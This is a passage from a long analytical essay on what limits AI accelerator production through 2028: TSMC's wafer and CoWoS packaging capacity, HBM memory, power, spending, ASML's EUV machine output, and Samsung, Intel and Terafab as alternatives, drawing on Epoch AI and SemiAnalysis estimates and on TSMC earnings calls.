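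TSMC's packaging capacity was probably fully booked, but the bookings covered output from lines that TSMC was still adding. A company that was short of packaging in early 2024 could have received far more of it by late 2025. Anyone who assumed that booked capacity was fixed would have greatly underestimated the supply of packaged accelerators.

The expansion didn't end the shortage. Wei said in July 2026 that packaging was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. In October he said demand still exceeded supply even though TSMC was adding a lot of capacity every year, according to NOWnews's *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026), a Taiwanese report of the call. So a shortage can last for years while supply multiplies, as long as demand grows just as fast.

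The number of accelerators TSMC can package depends on package size as well as wafer capacity, and packages are getting larger. TSMC measures them against the reticle limit, the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, which is about 858 square millimetres. It now mass-produces packages five times that size and is developing versions of nine and 14 times. A 300 mm wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size or five of the largest, and fewer in practice because rectangles don't fill a circle. The number of packages may therefore have grown more slowly than the number of CoWoS wafers, although each package can hold more silicon. TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel and should waste less space. Wei said in July that its new packaging line would need about another year to mature.

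### Why wafer fabs respond more slowly

TSMC is unlikely to expand leading-edge wafer capacity as fast as it expanded CoWoS. CoWoS started small, so adding about 55,000 wafers a month multiplied its capacity nearly fivefold. JPMorgan expects TSMC to add twice that much ordinary wafer capacity in 2027 alone, which would increase the total by only 8%.

An ordinary leading-edge wafer also needs far more equipment than a wafer of CoWoS bases. The wiring in a CoWoS base is measured in micrometres, roughly a thousand times the scale at which transistors are made. Making the base takes far fewer steps and no EUV machines. TSMC's budget reflects this difference, with advanced processes taking 70–80% of capital spending in 2026 ($42–51 billion) and packaging, testing, mask-making and other items together taking 10–20% ($6–13 billion). TSMC could probably double its packaging spending within its existing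 budget, but it could not do the same for leading-edge wafers.

TSMC already moves money between making wafers and packaging them. Wei explained in July that when a bottleneck appears, the company spends more on the tools that will relieve it. This is why he wouldn't give an exact figure for packaging.

Packaging lines can also go into a wider range of buildings. In 2024, for example, TSMC bought a factory in Tainan from the display-panel maker Innolux and began converting it into a packaging plant. A leading-edge fab needs a purpose-built clean room, very stable floors, and large supplies of power and ultrapure water, so reusing an old factory seldom saves time.

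TSMC can also let other companies do some of the packaging. It has signed an agreement with GlobalFoundries on packaging, according to AlphaSense. Wei welcomed EMIB-T, a rival packaging technology from Intel, because TSMC can sell more wafers if its customers have somewhere to get them packaged. He is much less willing to lose wafer orders. When discussing TSMC's expansion, he said in effect that the company has no intention of leaving business opportunities to others, according to 张's transcript.

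The CoWoS record is good evidence that a sold-out supplier can keep growing, but it is a poor guide to how fast wafer capacity will grow. TSMC's wafer plans are a better guide, and they point to leading-edge capacity growing by tens of percent a year, well short of doubling.

### Did TSMC invest too little?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, argues that TSMC's under-investment until 2025 helped cause the present shortage. Spending figures give this argument some support. TSMC's capital spending was about $30 billion in both 2021 and 2024, and rose to about $41 billion only in 2025. Revenue grew from about $57 billion in 2021 to $90 billion in 2024, so capital spending fell from more than half of revenue to about a third while AI demand was growing rapidly.

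TSMC's budget for 2026 is a record, but it is only about 35% of the revenue the company expects this year. Cash is not a constraint, since TSMC invested less than half of the cash its operations generated in the third quarter.

There is also an economic case for building more. At TSMC's gross margin of about 66%, a wafer that sells for $100 costs $34 to make. Much of that is the cost of the fab and its tools, which TSMC bears even when the line is idle. If the whole $34 were fixed in this way, an extra wafer of capacity would be worth having whenever the chance of selling it was better than about one in three. The threshold for a new fab is higher, because the $34 is an average that includes old fabs whose tools TSMC has already written off. New lines are also expensive at first, and TSMC expected the N2 ramp alone to take three to four percentage points off its gross margin in the second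 half of 2026. But even if the threshold were one in two, TSMC would seem to clear it easily, given its long queue of customers.

This calculation assumes that TSMC loses every sale it can't supply, which is probably wrong. Customers can't easily move a finished design to another foundry, so many will wait and buy later. While they wait, TSMC can charge more. It may therefore lose little by building too slowly, even when the cost to AI developers is high. However, Wei said in July that TSMC doesn't suddenly raise its prices fourfold or fivefold, because its customers couldn't survive it. If his account is accurate, I would put less weight on the pricing motive.

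TSMC says it is cautious about expanding because the demand it builds for may never arrive. Its customers' requests add up to more than they can all use, and consumer markets are weak. In October Wei said that TSMC was being prudent in its plans for 2027 because rising component prices were still hurting sales of cheaper devices. If AI spending slumped, TSMC would be left with expensive new fabs and few other buyers to fill them. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC makes decisions about new capacity carefully because they involve "big money".

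TSMC can't recover the time it lost by not expanding sooner. A fab approved in early 2023 would have reached full output between 2026 and 2028, when customers wanted it. But TSMC's revenue was falling in 2023 and few people foresaw how much AI hardware companies would buy, so it is hard to fault TSMC for not expanding its wafer capacity then. The criticism is stronger for 2024, when demand for AI chips was clear and CoWoS was in short supply, yet TSMC's total investment stayed at about $30 billion.

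Undersupply carries some risk for TSMC. JPMorgan says some customers have begun to consider Intel and Samsung as alternatives, and an analyst suggested to Wei in July that a market leader shouldn't want a long shortage. Wei replied that TSMC always takes competition into account when it plans capacity.

Wei has not promised that the shortage will end, and in October he said he could not tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow. 박 reports that on the same call TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. The two statements are compatible if Wei was thinking of the years after 2027, when the new N3 fabs and larger budgets begin to add capacity. Either way, TSMC expects to remain short of capacity through a year in which it more than doubles its N2 output.

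## Which runs out first: wafers, packaging, memory, power or money?

A shortage of wafers limits AI only if AI companies have enough of everything else. In 2025 TSMC could probably have made more leading-edge wafers for them, but they probably lacked the packaging and memory to turn those wafers into accelerators. By 2026 wafers were scarce too, and TSMC, its customers and outside analysts named different inputs as the scarcest.

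### How much of each input AI used in 2025

Epoch AI has published the most detailed public estimate of how much of the world's leading-edge logic, CoWoS packaging and HBM went into accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025. Because none of these companies publishes such figures, Epoch AI started from accelerator sales, which it inferred from revenue, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then subtracted production lags to estimate when those chips had used factory capacity.

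The next step was to convert chips into components. For logic, the formula in Epoch AI's later and fuller model is:

wafers used = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer if every die worked × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose a wafer has room for 60 dies, each accelerator needs two, 70% of dies work and 97% of packages succeed. A wafer then yields about 20 accelerators, so a million accelerators need about 49,000 wafers. Epoch AI calculates the number of CoWoS wafers in a similar way. It measures HBM in dollars, multiplying the memory in each accelerator by an estimated price per gigabyte.

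Epoch AI estimated the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price (about $20,000 for N3 and $17,500 for N5) and scaling the result up to include other foundries. It based its estimate of CoWoS packaging supply on analysts' estimates of capacity, and its estimate of HBM supply on Micron's estimates of the HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

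Nearly all of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the shares, and repeats this 10,000 times. Epoch AI reports the middle result and the range that contains 90% of the results.

In the first version of the estimate, the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of 3–5 nanometre logic. In the later, fuller version, they used 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic. The versions differ mostly because the later one counts more supply, including more CoWoS and about 3.8 million logic wafers for the year, against 3.2–3.5 million in the first. In both, accelerators used roughly 400,000 logic wafers.

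The estimate has several weaknesses. Epoch AI infers unit sales from revenue and takes die sizes and yields from public specifications, analysts and its own judgement. It probably undercounts Google and Amazon, whose unfinished chips don't appear on their balance sheets. According to Epoch AI's overview, the estimate also leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and several smaller designers. But outside estimates are fairly close. Epoch AI's count of TSMC's N3 wafers is 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in each quarter of 2025, and its figure for Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 is within 3% of JPMorgan's.

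AI accelerators would take a high share of HBM and CoWoS even if factories had plenty to spare, because hardly anything else uses them. The case that they were bottlenecks therefore rests more on reports that suppliers had sold out and on how the shares changed over time. The four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS around the end of 2024. Their share then fell to 83–86% as TSMC added capacity, and the industry reported unsold stocks of one CoWoS variant. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging seems to have been the tighter limit until early 2025, and memory by the end of the year.

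These four companies' HBM spending rose 2.6 times in 2025, while the whole market grew 1.9 times. The difference came from taking a larger share of the market from other buyers, partly because American export controls cut off Chinese buyers in December 2024. They can't repeat that gain, since they now buy nearly all the HBM there is.

### From 12% of wafers to 86%

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article from March, describe a very different situation for logic chips. They expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They also expected TSMC to run N3 above 100% of its nominal capacity in late 2026, which it can do by speeding up its lines and moving some steps to other fabs.

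These shares are compatible with Epoch AI's 12% because they measure different things. Epoch AI compared accelerators with the world's N3 and N5 output in 2025. Chiam and colleagues compared all AI-related chips, including the CPUs that run AI servers and the network chips that connect them, with N3 output alone in later years. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) mistakenly describes the whole 86% as going to accelerators.

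The biggest difference is the move to N3. In 2025 most accelerators, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips and Amazon's Trainium2, used N5-family processes. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 are joining Google's latest TPUs on N3. AI companies are therefore moving to the same process while also buying more chips.

SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC shipped about 385,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or 1.5 million a year at that rate. AI's share of nearly 60% would be about 900,000 wafers. If AI also needs 400,000 N5 wafers, as many as all accelerators used in 2025, its total would be 1.3 million. The industry was making about 4.3 million N3 and N5 wafers a year by late 2025, so this rough calculation puts AI's share in 2026 at about 30% by Epoch AI's measure. Part of the increase comes from counting CPUs and network chips.

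### How far reallocation can go

AI's present share of an input also limits how much more AI could get without new capacity. If AI took all of that input, its supply would be multiplied by one divided by its present share.

| Input and year | AI's share | AI's supply could rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| N3 and N5 wafers, 2025 | 12% | 8.3 times its level |
| N3 wafers, 2026 | Just under 60% | 1.7 times |
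| N3 wafers, 2027 | 86% | 1.2 times |
| CoWoS packaging, 2025 | 87% | 1.1 times |
| HBM, 2025 | 90% | 1.1 times |

The 8.3 was not achievable, because so little packaging and memory was left over that accelerator output in 2025 could have grown by only about a tenth, however many wafers TSMC reassigned. To free all the wafers, TSMC would also have had to stop making leading-edge chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers, as well as the CPUs that AI servers need. The wafers also aren't interchangeable, since a company with an N3 design can't use N5 capacity until TSMC converts the line.

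The N3 figures are closer to what TSMC could do, and they suggest that it will soon have few N3 wafers left to reallocate to AI. Raising AI's share from 60% to 86% would give AI 1.4 times as many N3 wafers in 2027 even if total output stayed flat. After that, taking every remaining wafer would add only another 16%. From 2028, AI's supply of N3 wafers can therefore grow quickly only if TSMC makes more. AI companies could still displace other buyers on N2, but phone makers are moving there too, partly because N3 is in such short supply.

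Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026) allows a cruder check. It reports that high-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21%. If all the smartphone revenue shifted to high-performance computing, that segment would grow by less than a third. The figures cover all of TSMC's processes, and high-performance computing includes ordinary PC and server chips, so AI has somewhat more room to grow than this suggests.

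Phone makers are still the most likely source of extra wafers for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues expected them to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and calculated that a quarter of these would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 680,000 H200s, its main accelerator at the time, in the last quarter of 2024.

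That quarter comes to about 109,000 wafers, which would increase AI's N3 supply by only around 12%. It also implies six or seven Rubins per wafer. This seems low for a chip with two large compute dies, so the wafer count may include the CPUs and network chips that go with each GPU. If it doesn't, 109,000 wafers could probably make well over 700,000 Rubins.

It isn't clear that phone makers will give up that many wafers. There were signs that rising memory prices would cut phone sales by 10% or more in 2026. But in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that TSMC mostly supplies expensive phones, whose buyers care less about the price of memory. TSMC's phone revenue still grew in the third quarter, though less than half as fast as its computing revenue, which grew 22%, and orders for the autumn launches may be hiding a decline. So far, AI has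 gained share mainly by growing faster than phones.

### Memory

AI uses 90% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the supply can still grow. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers, so memory makers can produce more of it by using wafers that would otherwise have become ordinary DRAM.

However, HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues. They expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation arriving in 2026, and to rise further with HBM4E in 2027. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of all DRAM bits in 2026, which at those ratios would take roughly a quarter of DRAM wafers.

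The ratio also reduces what AI would gain from a slump in consumer electronics. The authors estimated that a 25% fall in shipments of phones, PCs and other devices would free ordinary DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. If used for HBM, the same wafers would meet only 20–27% of that demand, and only if memory makers had the equipment to stack the chips. The authors expected consumer shipments to fall by 10–15%, which would free perhaps half as much, and thought memory makers had already planned for a fall of that size.

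Demand for HBM can rise even if the number of accelerators doesn't. Nvidia's B300 and Rubin each have 50% more memory than the B200, and SemiAnalysis expected Rubin Ultra to need about four times as much as Rubin. Nvidia also wants faster HBM4, which memory makers have struggled to produce at good yields. In March, Micron was further behind than SK Hynix and Samsung.

Memory makers may not want to switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM used to earn much higher margins, but by early 2026 the shortage had raised ordinary DRAM margins to near or above those of contracted HBM. AI companies would therefore have to offer more for HBM. SemiAnalysis expected this to become clearer in 2027, when new HBM prices take effect.

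Memory companies' profits show how scarce their products are. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Samsung forecast a third-quarter operating profit more than 780% higher than a year earlier. On the July call, Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC's was about 68%. The gap in margins doesn't mean memory is scarcer than wafers, because TSMC has chosen not to raise its prices as far as it could.

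It is uncertain when the memory shortage will end. Micron said in December 2025 that it expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026, but didn't say for how long. Chiam and colleagues expected server demand to outweigh weakness in phones and PCs for two years, until about early 2028. Nvidia has signed multiyear supply agreements, which it would have less reason to do if it expected plenty of cheap memory in 2027. Memory makers are also short of clean-room space, so they face some of the same construction delays as TSMC.

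### Packaging

SemiAnalysis and TSMC disagree about how scarce packaging is. In March, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that wafer fabrication had become the main bottleneck and that the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing. In July, TSMC's Wei told analysts that packaging was limiting his customers' growth. According to TSMC's transcript, he added that packaging and testing capacity was still short and that "the gap is bigger", which seems to mean bigger than the gap in wafers but could mean that the gap had grown.

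Both accounts may be right. SemiAnalysis explains that TSMC sizes its CoWoS capacity to match its supply of N3 wafers, because extra packaging would be useless without chips to package. Planning this way will often leave both tight at once, so a small surprise, such as larger packages or a shortage of testers, can make packaging the bottleneck within months. A packaging shortage should also end sooner than a wafer shortage, since TSMC can add packaging capacity faster than it can build fabs.

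Wei also had reasons to emphasize packaging. He was answering questions about Intel's EMIB-T, and it suited him to present a competitor's product as helpful to TSMC. In the same session, he called the overall gap "very big" and began to say what it was bigger than, then stopped and said he didn't want to comment on memory.

Customers can also get packaging from companies other than TSMC. SemiAnalysis reports that Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's technology to different degrees, and that Nvidia has used Amkor to package H200s for China. Intel said in July that it was preparing to expand EMIB-T production for customers' 2027 products, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. In October, an analyst asked TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, whether the company would help customers who chose Intel's packaging and then couldn't get enough, and he said it would.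 TSMC may therefore expect to have some packaging capacity to spare in 2027, but it could also keep the promise by making other customers wait.

On the same call, Huang promised to ensure enough CoWoS capacity for TSMC's customers, according to Focus Taiwan. He gave no date. Analysts' benchmarks collected by Epoch AI put capacity at 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier. Capacity nearly doubled in 2025.

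Where TSMC packages chips matters less than how many it can package in a year. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* notes that TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so even chips made in Arizona have to go there. The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State* (2026) calls these round trips one of the company's biggest bottlenecks, but they only delay chips and don't reduce TSMC's annual packaging capacity. The same article says TSMC aims to have CoWoS capacity in Arizona by 2029.

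### Power and buildings

Unlike a shortage of chip inputs, a shortage of electricity or data centres slows the use of accelerators before it slows their production. If a data centre is late, factories keep making accelerators, but the chips wait in storage and the computing capacity in use grows more slowly. Buyers reduce their orders only once they have more chips than they can install.

The rental price of accelerators can't show which limit is binding. Chiam and colleagues found in March that rental prices were rising even for old Hopper GPUs, and that no cloud company they asked had a small cluster available. Either a shortage of chips or a shortage of places to plug them in could cause this. Stocks of uninstalled accelerators are better evidence of which one is short.

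Microsoft had uninstalled chips in late 2025. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that he couldn't plug them in because he lacked powered buildings. Nvidia itself had few unsold accelerators. Epoch AI's figures suggest that its finished stock in January 2026 was equal to about a month of production, excluding the H200s meant for China. But Nvidia's accounts don't show how many chips its customers have in their warehouses.

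In January Wei said he had also looked at the supply of turbines, nuclear power, server racks and cooling systems, and that everything was "so far, so good". By October TSMC was sending its own teams to American data centres to check construction and power. According to 聯合新聞網's *台積前進德州 魏哲家證實已派團隊評估設廠*, Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared. After taking all this into account, TSMC still judged that demand exceeded supply.

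These visits are better evidence than customers' answers, because customers want TSMC to build more. But TSMC has published no results, so outsiders have only Wei's summary. TSMC can also learn little from the visits about demand for its new fabs. A team can see whether a data centre will be ready for chips made this year or next, but a fab approved in 2026 will mostly supply data centres that nobody has started to build.

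ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*, a Russian article based on The Register's coverage, is less reassuring. It cites a June report that builders had started only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. A large data centre not started by June is very unlikely to open that year. The article also mentions local resistance to connecting a large Oracle data centre in Wisconsin to the grid.

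This suggests that the "well prepared" cloud companies aren't typical of everyone planning a data centre. It doesn't mean that half of the year's accelerators can't be installed, because the count may include many speculative or small projects, and companies can put new accelerators into existing buildings or send them to other countries.

Even a modest increase in chips requires a lot of power. A Rubin GPU draws roughly 2 kilowatts, so the 700,000 that SemiAnalysis imagined making from wafers meant for phone chips would need at least 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Epoch AI expected in 2024 that power would constrain AI before chip production did. The evidence in 2026 suggests that chip production is constraining the largest buyers first, though some individual sites are clearly short of power.

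### Money and falling demand

Accelerator components cost little compared with what companies spend on AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' accelerators needed about $52 billion of components in 2025, including $31.5 billion of HBM but only $7 billion of logic wafers. At the last quarter's rate, components would cost about $70 billion a year. Asia Today's *TSMC CEO “AI발 반도체 수요, 향후 수년간 공급 초과할 것”*, relaying Bloomberg, puts the large data-centre operators' AI spending in 2026 at $725 billion, more than ten times that $70 billion.

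AI companies can therefore afford to outbid phone makers for wafers. Doubling the price of logic wafers in 2025 would have raised total component costs by only 13%. It is less clear whether buyers can keep paying for everything around the chips, including Nvidia's profit margin, servers, buildings and power.

Wei said in January that he had checked the cloud companies' finances and found them "very rich". This is reassuring about companies like Google and Microsoft, but less so about AI developers and smaller cloud companies that depend on investors or borrowing. There are few signs so far that money is limiting chip orders. One possible sign is that Tesla cut its 2026 capital budget from over $25 billion to about $20 billion, as Observer reports, but Tesla isn't one of the main buyers of accelerators, and the cut may have nothing to do with AI.

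Developers could also choose to buy less. In autumn 2026, fears about AI's dangers led to calls for American laboratories to slow down. According to The Straits Times, Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told AFP that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, whether because of funding costs or because laboratories were developing new models more slowly.

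If AI demand fell, chipmakers' share prices would react quickly, but factory output might not fall for some time. In October Wei said AI demand was still "far above" what TSMC could supply, according to KSAT's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). An analyst on the July call thought demand for N3 and newer processes was 30–50% above supply. If so, demand could fall by 23–33% before TSMC had idle lines. The actual margin is probably smaller, because customers together request more than they need and would withdraw some requests as soon as the queue got shorter.

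Demand for accelerators also may not fall as much as the pace of development, because a laboratory that postpones a training run can use the chips to serve its existing models. Orders would fall much further if the slowdown also reduced revenue, or if investors concluded that the expected growth wouldn't happen.

The longer-term effect on supply could be larger. If demand fell in 2027, TSMC would probably postpone some of the fabs and tools planned for 2029 and 2030, as it postponed projects in 2022. A short dip could then leave AI companies with fewer wafers in those years, even if demand had recovered.

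### The scarcest input, year by year

Chips look scarcer than power or money in late 2026, at least for the largest buyers. Wafers, packaging and memory are too close to rank with public data. N3 wafers and HBM seem the most likely constraints in 2027, because both take longer to expand than packaging.

Power could become the tighter limit in 2028. New accelerators need new power and buildings unless they replace old ones. If one year's chips need 40% more electricity than the previous year's, companies must connect 40% more new power than they did the year before. They would have to keep building data centres faster each year just as TSMC's new N3 fabs start production.

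The entries for 2027 and 2028 are forecasts.

| Period | Scarcest input | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CoWoS packaging | TSMC, at the time |
| 2024 to early 2025 | CoWoS packaging, with memory also tight | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | HBM | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025, at Microsoft | Powered buildings | Nadella |
| January 2026 | TSMC's chips | Cloud companies, as relayed by Wei |
| March 2026 | N3 wafers, then memory | Chiam and colleagues |
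| July 2026 | Packaging, with wafers also short | Wei |
| October 2026 | Chips, not data centres or power | Wei, after TSMC's site visits |
| 2027 | N3 wafers; HBM if phone makers give up enough wafers | Chiam and colleagues |
| 2028 | N3 wafers until about spring, then unclear | Chiam and colleagues for the wafers; Wei expects strong demand but doesn't rule out a dip |

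## Can other factories and more lithography machines raise the total?

Samsung and Intel both make chips on processes that they market as rivals to TSMC's N2, and Musk wants Terafab to join them. If TSMC's wafers run short, AI companies could in principle order from these competitors instead. But every leading-edge factory needs EUV machines, which only ASML makes. As long as ASML can't supply everyone, each machine it sells to Samsung leaves one fewer for TSMC.

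### How fast ASML is expanding

ASML shipped 44 EUV machines of its standard type in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) said it would ship about 65 in 2026 and add about 30% to its capacity in 2027, which implies about 85 machines. For 2028, it said only that it was looking into another 30% increase, which would mean about 110 machines. On TSMC's call the next day, a Morgan Stanley analyst already treated the 2028 increase as announced.

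By October, ASML expected demand to exceed supply in both years, even with these increases. It was looking for ways to make more than 110 machines in 2028, and some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

ASML's own suppliers limit how fast it can expand, as Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, explained in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Zeiss, a German company, makes the optics, about 18 curved mirrors for each machine, so 110 machines a year would require nearly 2,000 almost flawless mirrors. Dylan Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and said that new staff would take a long time to train. Cymer, which ASML owns, makes the light source, in which a laser hits falling droplets of tin.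 Dylan Patel thought these suppliers were expanding too slowly because they didn't believe the AI forecasts.

Buyers could pay ASML far more for EUV machines with little effect on their total costs. Patel estimates that the machines behind a gigawatt of AI chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre and everything in it costs about $50 billion. But a higher price would produce more machines only after the suppliers had hired and trained people.

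Patel was probably too pessimistic about ASML. He predicted it would make only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, even if it expanded very aggressively. Four months later, ASML was considering about 110 for 2028. It also expects to ship nearly 50% more machines in 2026 than in 2025, which is fast growth for such a complicated supply chain.

Chipmakers can also buy upgrades from ASML, many of them software, that let their existing machines process more wafers per hour with little downtime. A new model due in early 2027 can process up to 260 wafers per hour, compared with 230 for the current one.

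### Patel's estimate of 200 gigawatts

Patel's calculation starts from the number of wafers needed to make enough AI chips to fill a one-gigawatt data centre. For Nvidia's Rubin, he gives 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. An EUV machine exposes each wafer several times, once for each layer that needs it, and Patel calls each exposure a pass.

- The N3 wafers need about 20 passes each, or 1.1 million in total.
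- The N5 and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
- One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year.
- Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.

He doesn't give the number of passes for a DRAM wafer. If an N5 wafer takes about 14, his total implies nearly five per DRAM wafer, and memory would account for about 40% of the EUV work.

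Patel estimated that 250 to 300 EUV machines were already in use. He added 70 for 2026, 80 for 2027 and more each year after that, reaching 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, those machines could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips.

It takes 3.5 machines a full year to make one gigawatt's worth of chips, so 700 machines could make 200 gigawatts' worth every year. The stock of AI chips in use could be larger than 200 gigawatts. Patel compared the annual output with the goal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of it.

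The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Machines per gigawatt | Machines making AI chips | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 3.5 | 700 | 200 |
| Half of the EUV work is for phones, PCs and other products | 3.5 | 350 | 100 |
| 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 2.6 | 700 | 267 |
| 25% more working chips per logic wafer | 3.1 | 700 | 225 |
| Twice as many memory wafers per gigawatt | 4.9 | 700 | 143 |
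| Machines delivered in 2030 come too late to count | 3.5 | 600 | 171 |
| ASML makes 110 machines in 2028 and in each later year | 3.5 | 755 | 216 |

AI's share of the machines matters most, and Patel said AI wouldn't get all of them. AI takes perhaps 30% of N3 and N5 wafers in 2026, so even half of all EUV work in 2030 would be a big increase. That makes 100 gigawatts a year a more realistic limit than 200.

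Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is probably closer to real output than ASML's ratings of 230 and 260. The ratings assume a fairly light exposure and no interruptions, and many of the machines in use are older and slower. Wafer output in 2025 gives a rough check. By the end of that year the industry was making about 1.5 million N3 wafers and 2.8 million N5 wafers a year, which required about 69 million passes. At Patel's speed, that would take nearly 120 machines, leaving 130 to 180 for memory, N2 and research. At 200 wafers an hour, it would take only 44, which would leave many machines idle and make it hard to explain why chipmakers are so eager to buy more. Upgrades and newer machines should raise the real speed above Patel's figure by 2030.

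Demand for memory could lower the result. SemiAnalysis expects Rubin Ultra to need about four times as much memory as Rubin, although each package will also contain more logic and draw more power. ASML says the latest generations of DRAM also need more EUV lithography.

### Will EUV machines run short before factories do?

Patel expects ASML to become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. TSMC's plans suggest EUV supply will be tight by then but adequate for TSMC.

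JPMorgan expects TSMC to add capacity for 292,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 2028 together. If each wafer needed 20 passes, TSMC would need about 120 more machines. ASML plans to make about 195 in those two years, so TSMC would take roughly 60% of them. The real share could be lower, since some of the new capacity will be for older processes, or higher if N2 needs more passes than N3.

Samsung, Intel and the memory makers would have to share the other 75 or so machines. Memory makers are buying heavily, and ASML expects its revenue from them to rise 75% in 2026, three times as fast as its revenue from advanced logic. Another company could therefore get enough machines for a fab or two, but probably not enough to expand on TSMC's scale.

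ASML said in July that it was close to having all the EUV orders it needed for 2027, and that it already had many for 2028. A company that decides in late 2026 to build a new leading-edge fab may therefore have to wait until 2028 or later for its EUV machines.

A newer type of EUV machine, called High-NA, can print finer detail and may replace several passes with one. It won't help TSMC much before 2030. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC would start using the machines in 2030, when he expects them to be mature and affordable enough.

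### Samsung

Samsung is the most obvious alternative to TSMC. It makes 2 nanometre chips in South Korea and is preparing a second site in Taylor, Texas. It planned to open the Taylor factory in 2024 but postponed the opening, reportedly because it had too few customers.

Press reports put Samsung's 2 nanometre yield near 60%. That may sound close to the 50–85% that is typical of advanced processes, but yield depends on the size of the die. In the simplest model:

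yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area)

If the 60% refers to a phone chip of one square centimetre, Samsung's process has about 0.5 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, fewer than 2% of eight-square-centimetre accelerator dies would be free of defects. The real yield would be much higher, because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. Still, a process that is good enough for phones can be far from ready for large AI chips.

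In July 2025 Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract that runs to the end of 2033, and Musk said that Samsung's Taylor factory would make Tesla's AI6 chip under it. At $20,000 a wafer, the contract would pay for about 825,000 wafers, or roughly 10,000 a month if production runs from 2027 to 2033. Musk called the contract value a minimum and expected to buy several times as much. But Tesla designs these chips partly for cars and robots, so not all of the wafers would add to data-centre supply. Chosun reported in March that Samsung had also won orders from Nvidia.

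Samsung can easily afford to expand because of its memory profits, but those profits also give it a reason to use its EUV machines for DRAM. An accelerator needs both logic and memory, so moving machines from DRAM to Samsung's foundry might not increase AI compute.

### Intel

Intel is making its own PC processors in volume on a process called 18A. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel prints some 18A layers with High-NA machines, with yields matching those of standard EUV machines. This is weak evidence of how many finished chips work, because High-NA machines print only some of the layers.

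Intel's next process, 14A, will matter more to other companies designing chips now. Intel plans to start using High-NA for 14A in 2028. If production begins that year and takes one to two years to ramp up, Intel won't make many AI chips for others on 14A before 2029 or 2030. Intel could offer 18A sooner, but it needs that capacity for its own products.

Intel can help sooner with packaging. Its planned expansion of EMIB-T packaging could increase the number of finished accelerators, even if Intel makes none of the logic dies, until the supply of wafers or memory becomes the tighter limit.

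### Terafab

SpaceX plans to build Terafab in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. The first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion, according to *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* (Zhang, 2026). Intel joined the project in April and is due to provide expertise in design, manufacturing and packaging. But SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework and must still negotiate specific projects, schedules and spending, according to a SpaceX filing.

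Musk aims for Terafab to produce a test chip in May or June 2027 and begin volume production in the second half of 2028, though he called the schedule very uncertain, according to Observer. That would be only about two years after the Texas governor announced the site in August 2026. TSMC may match that pace at its new fab in Tainan, where it already has buildings, staff and suppliers, but Terafab's owners have never run a leading-edge fab.

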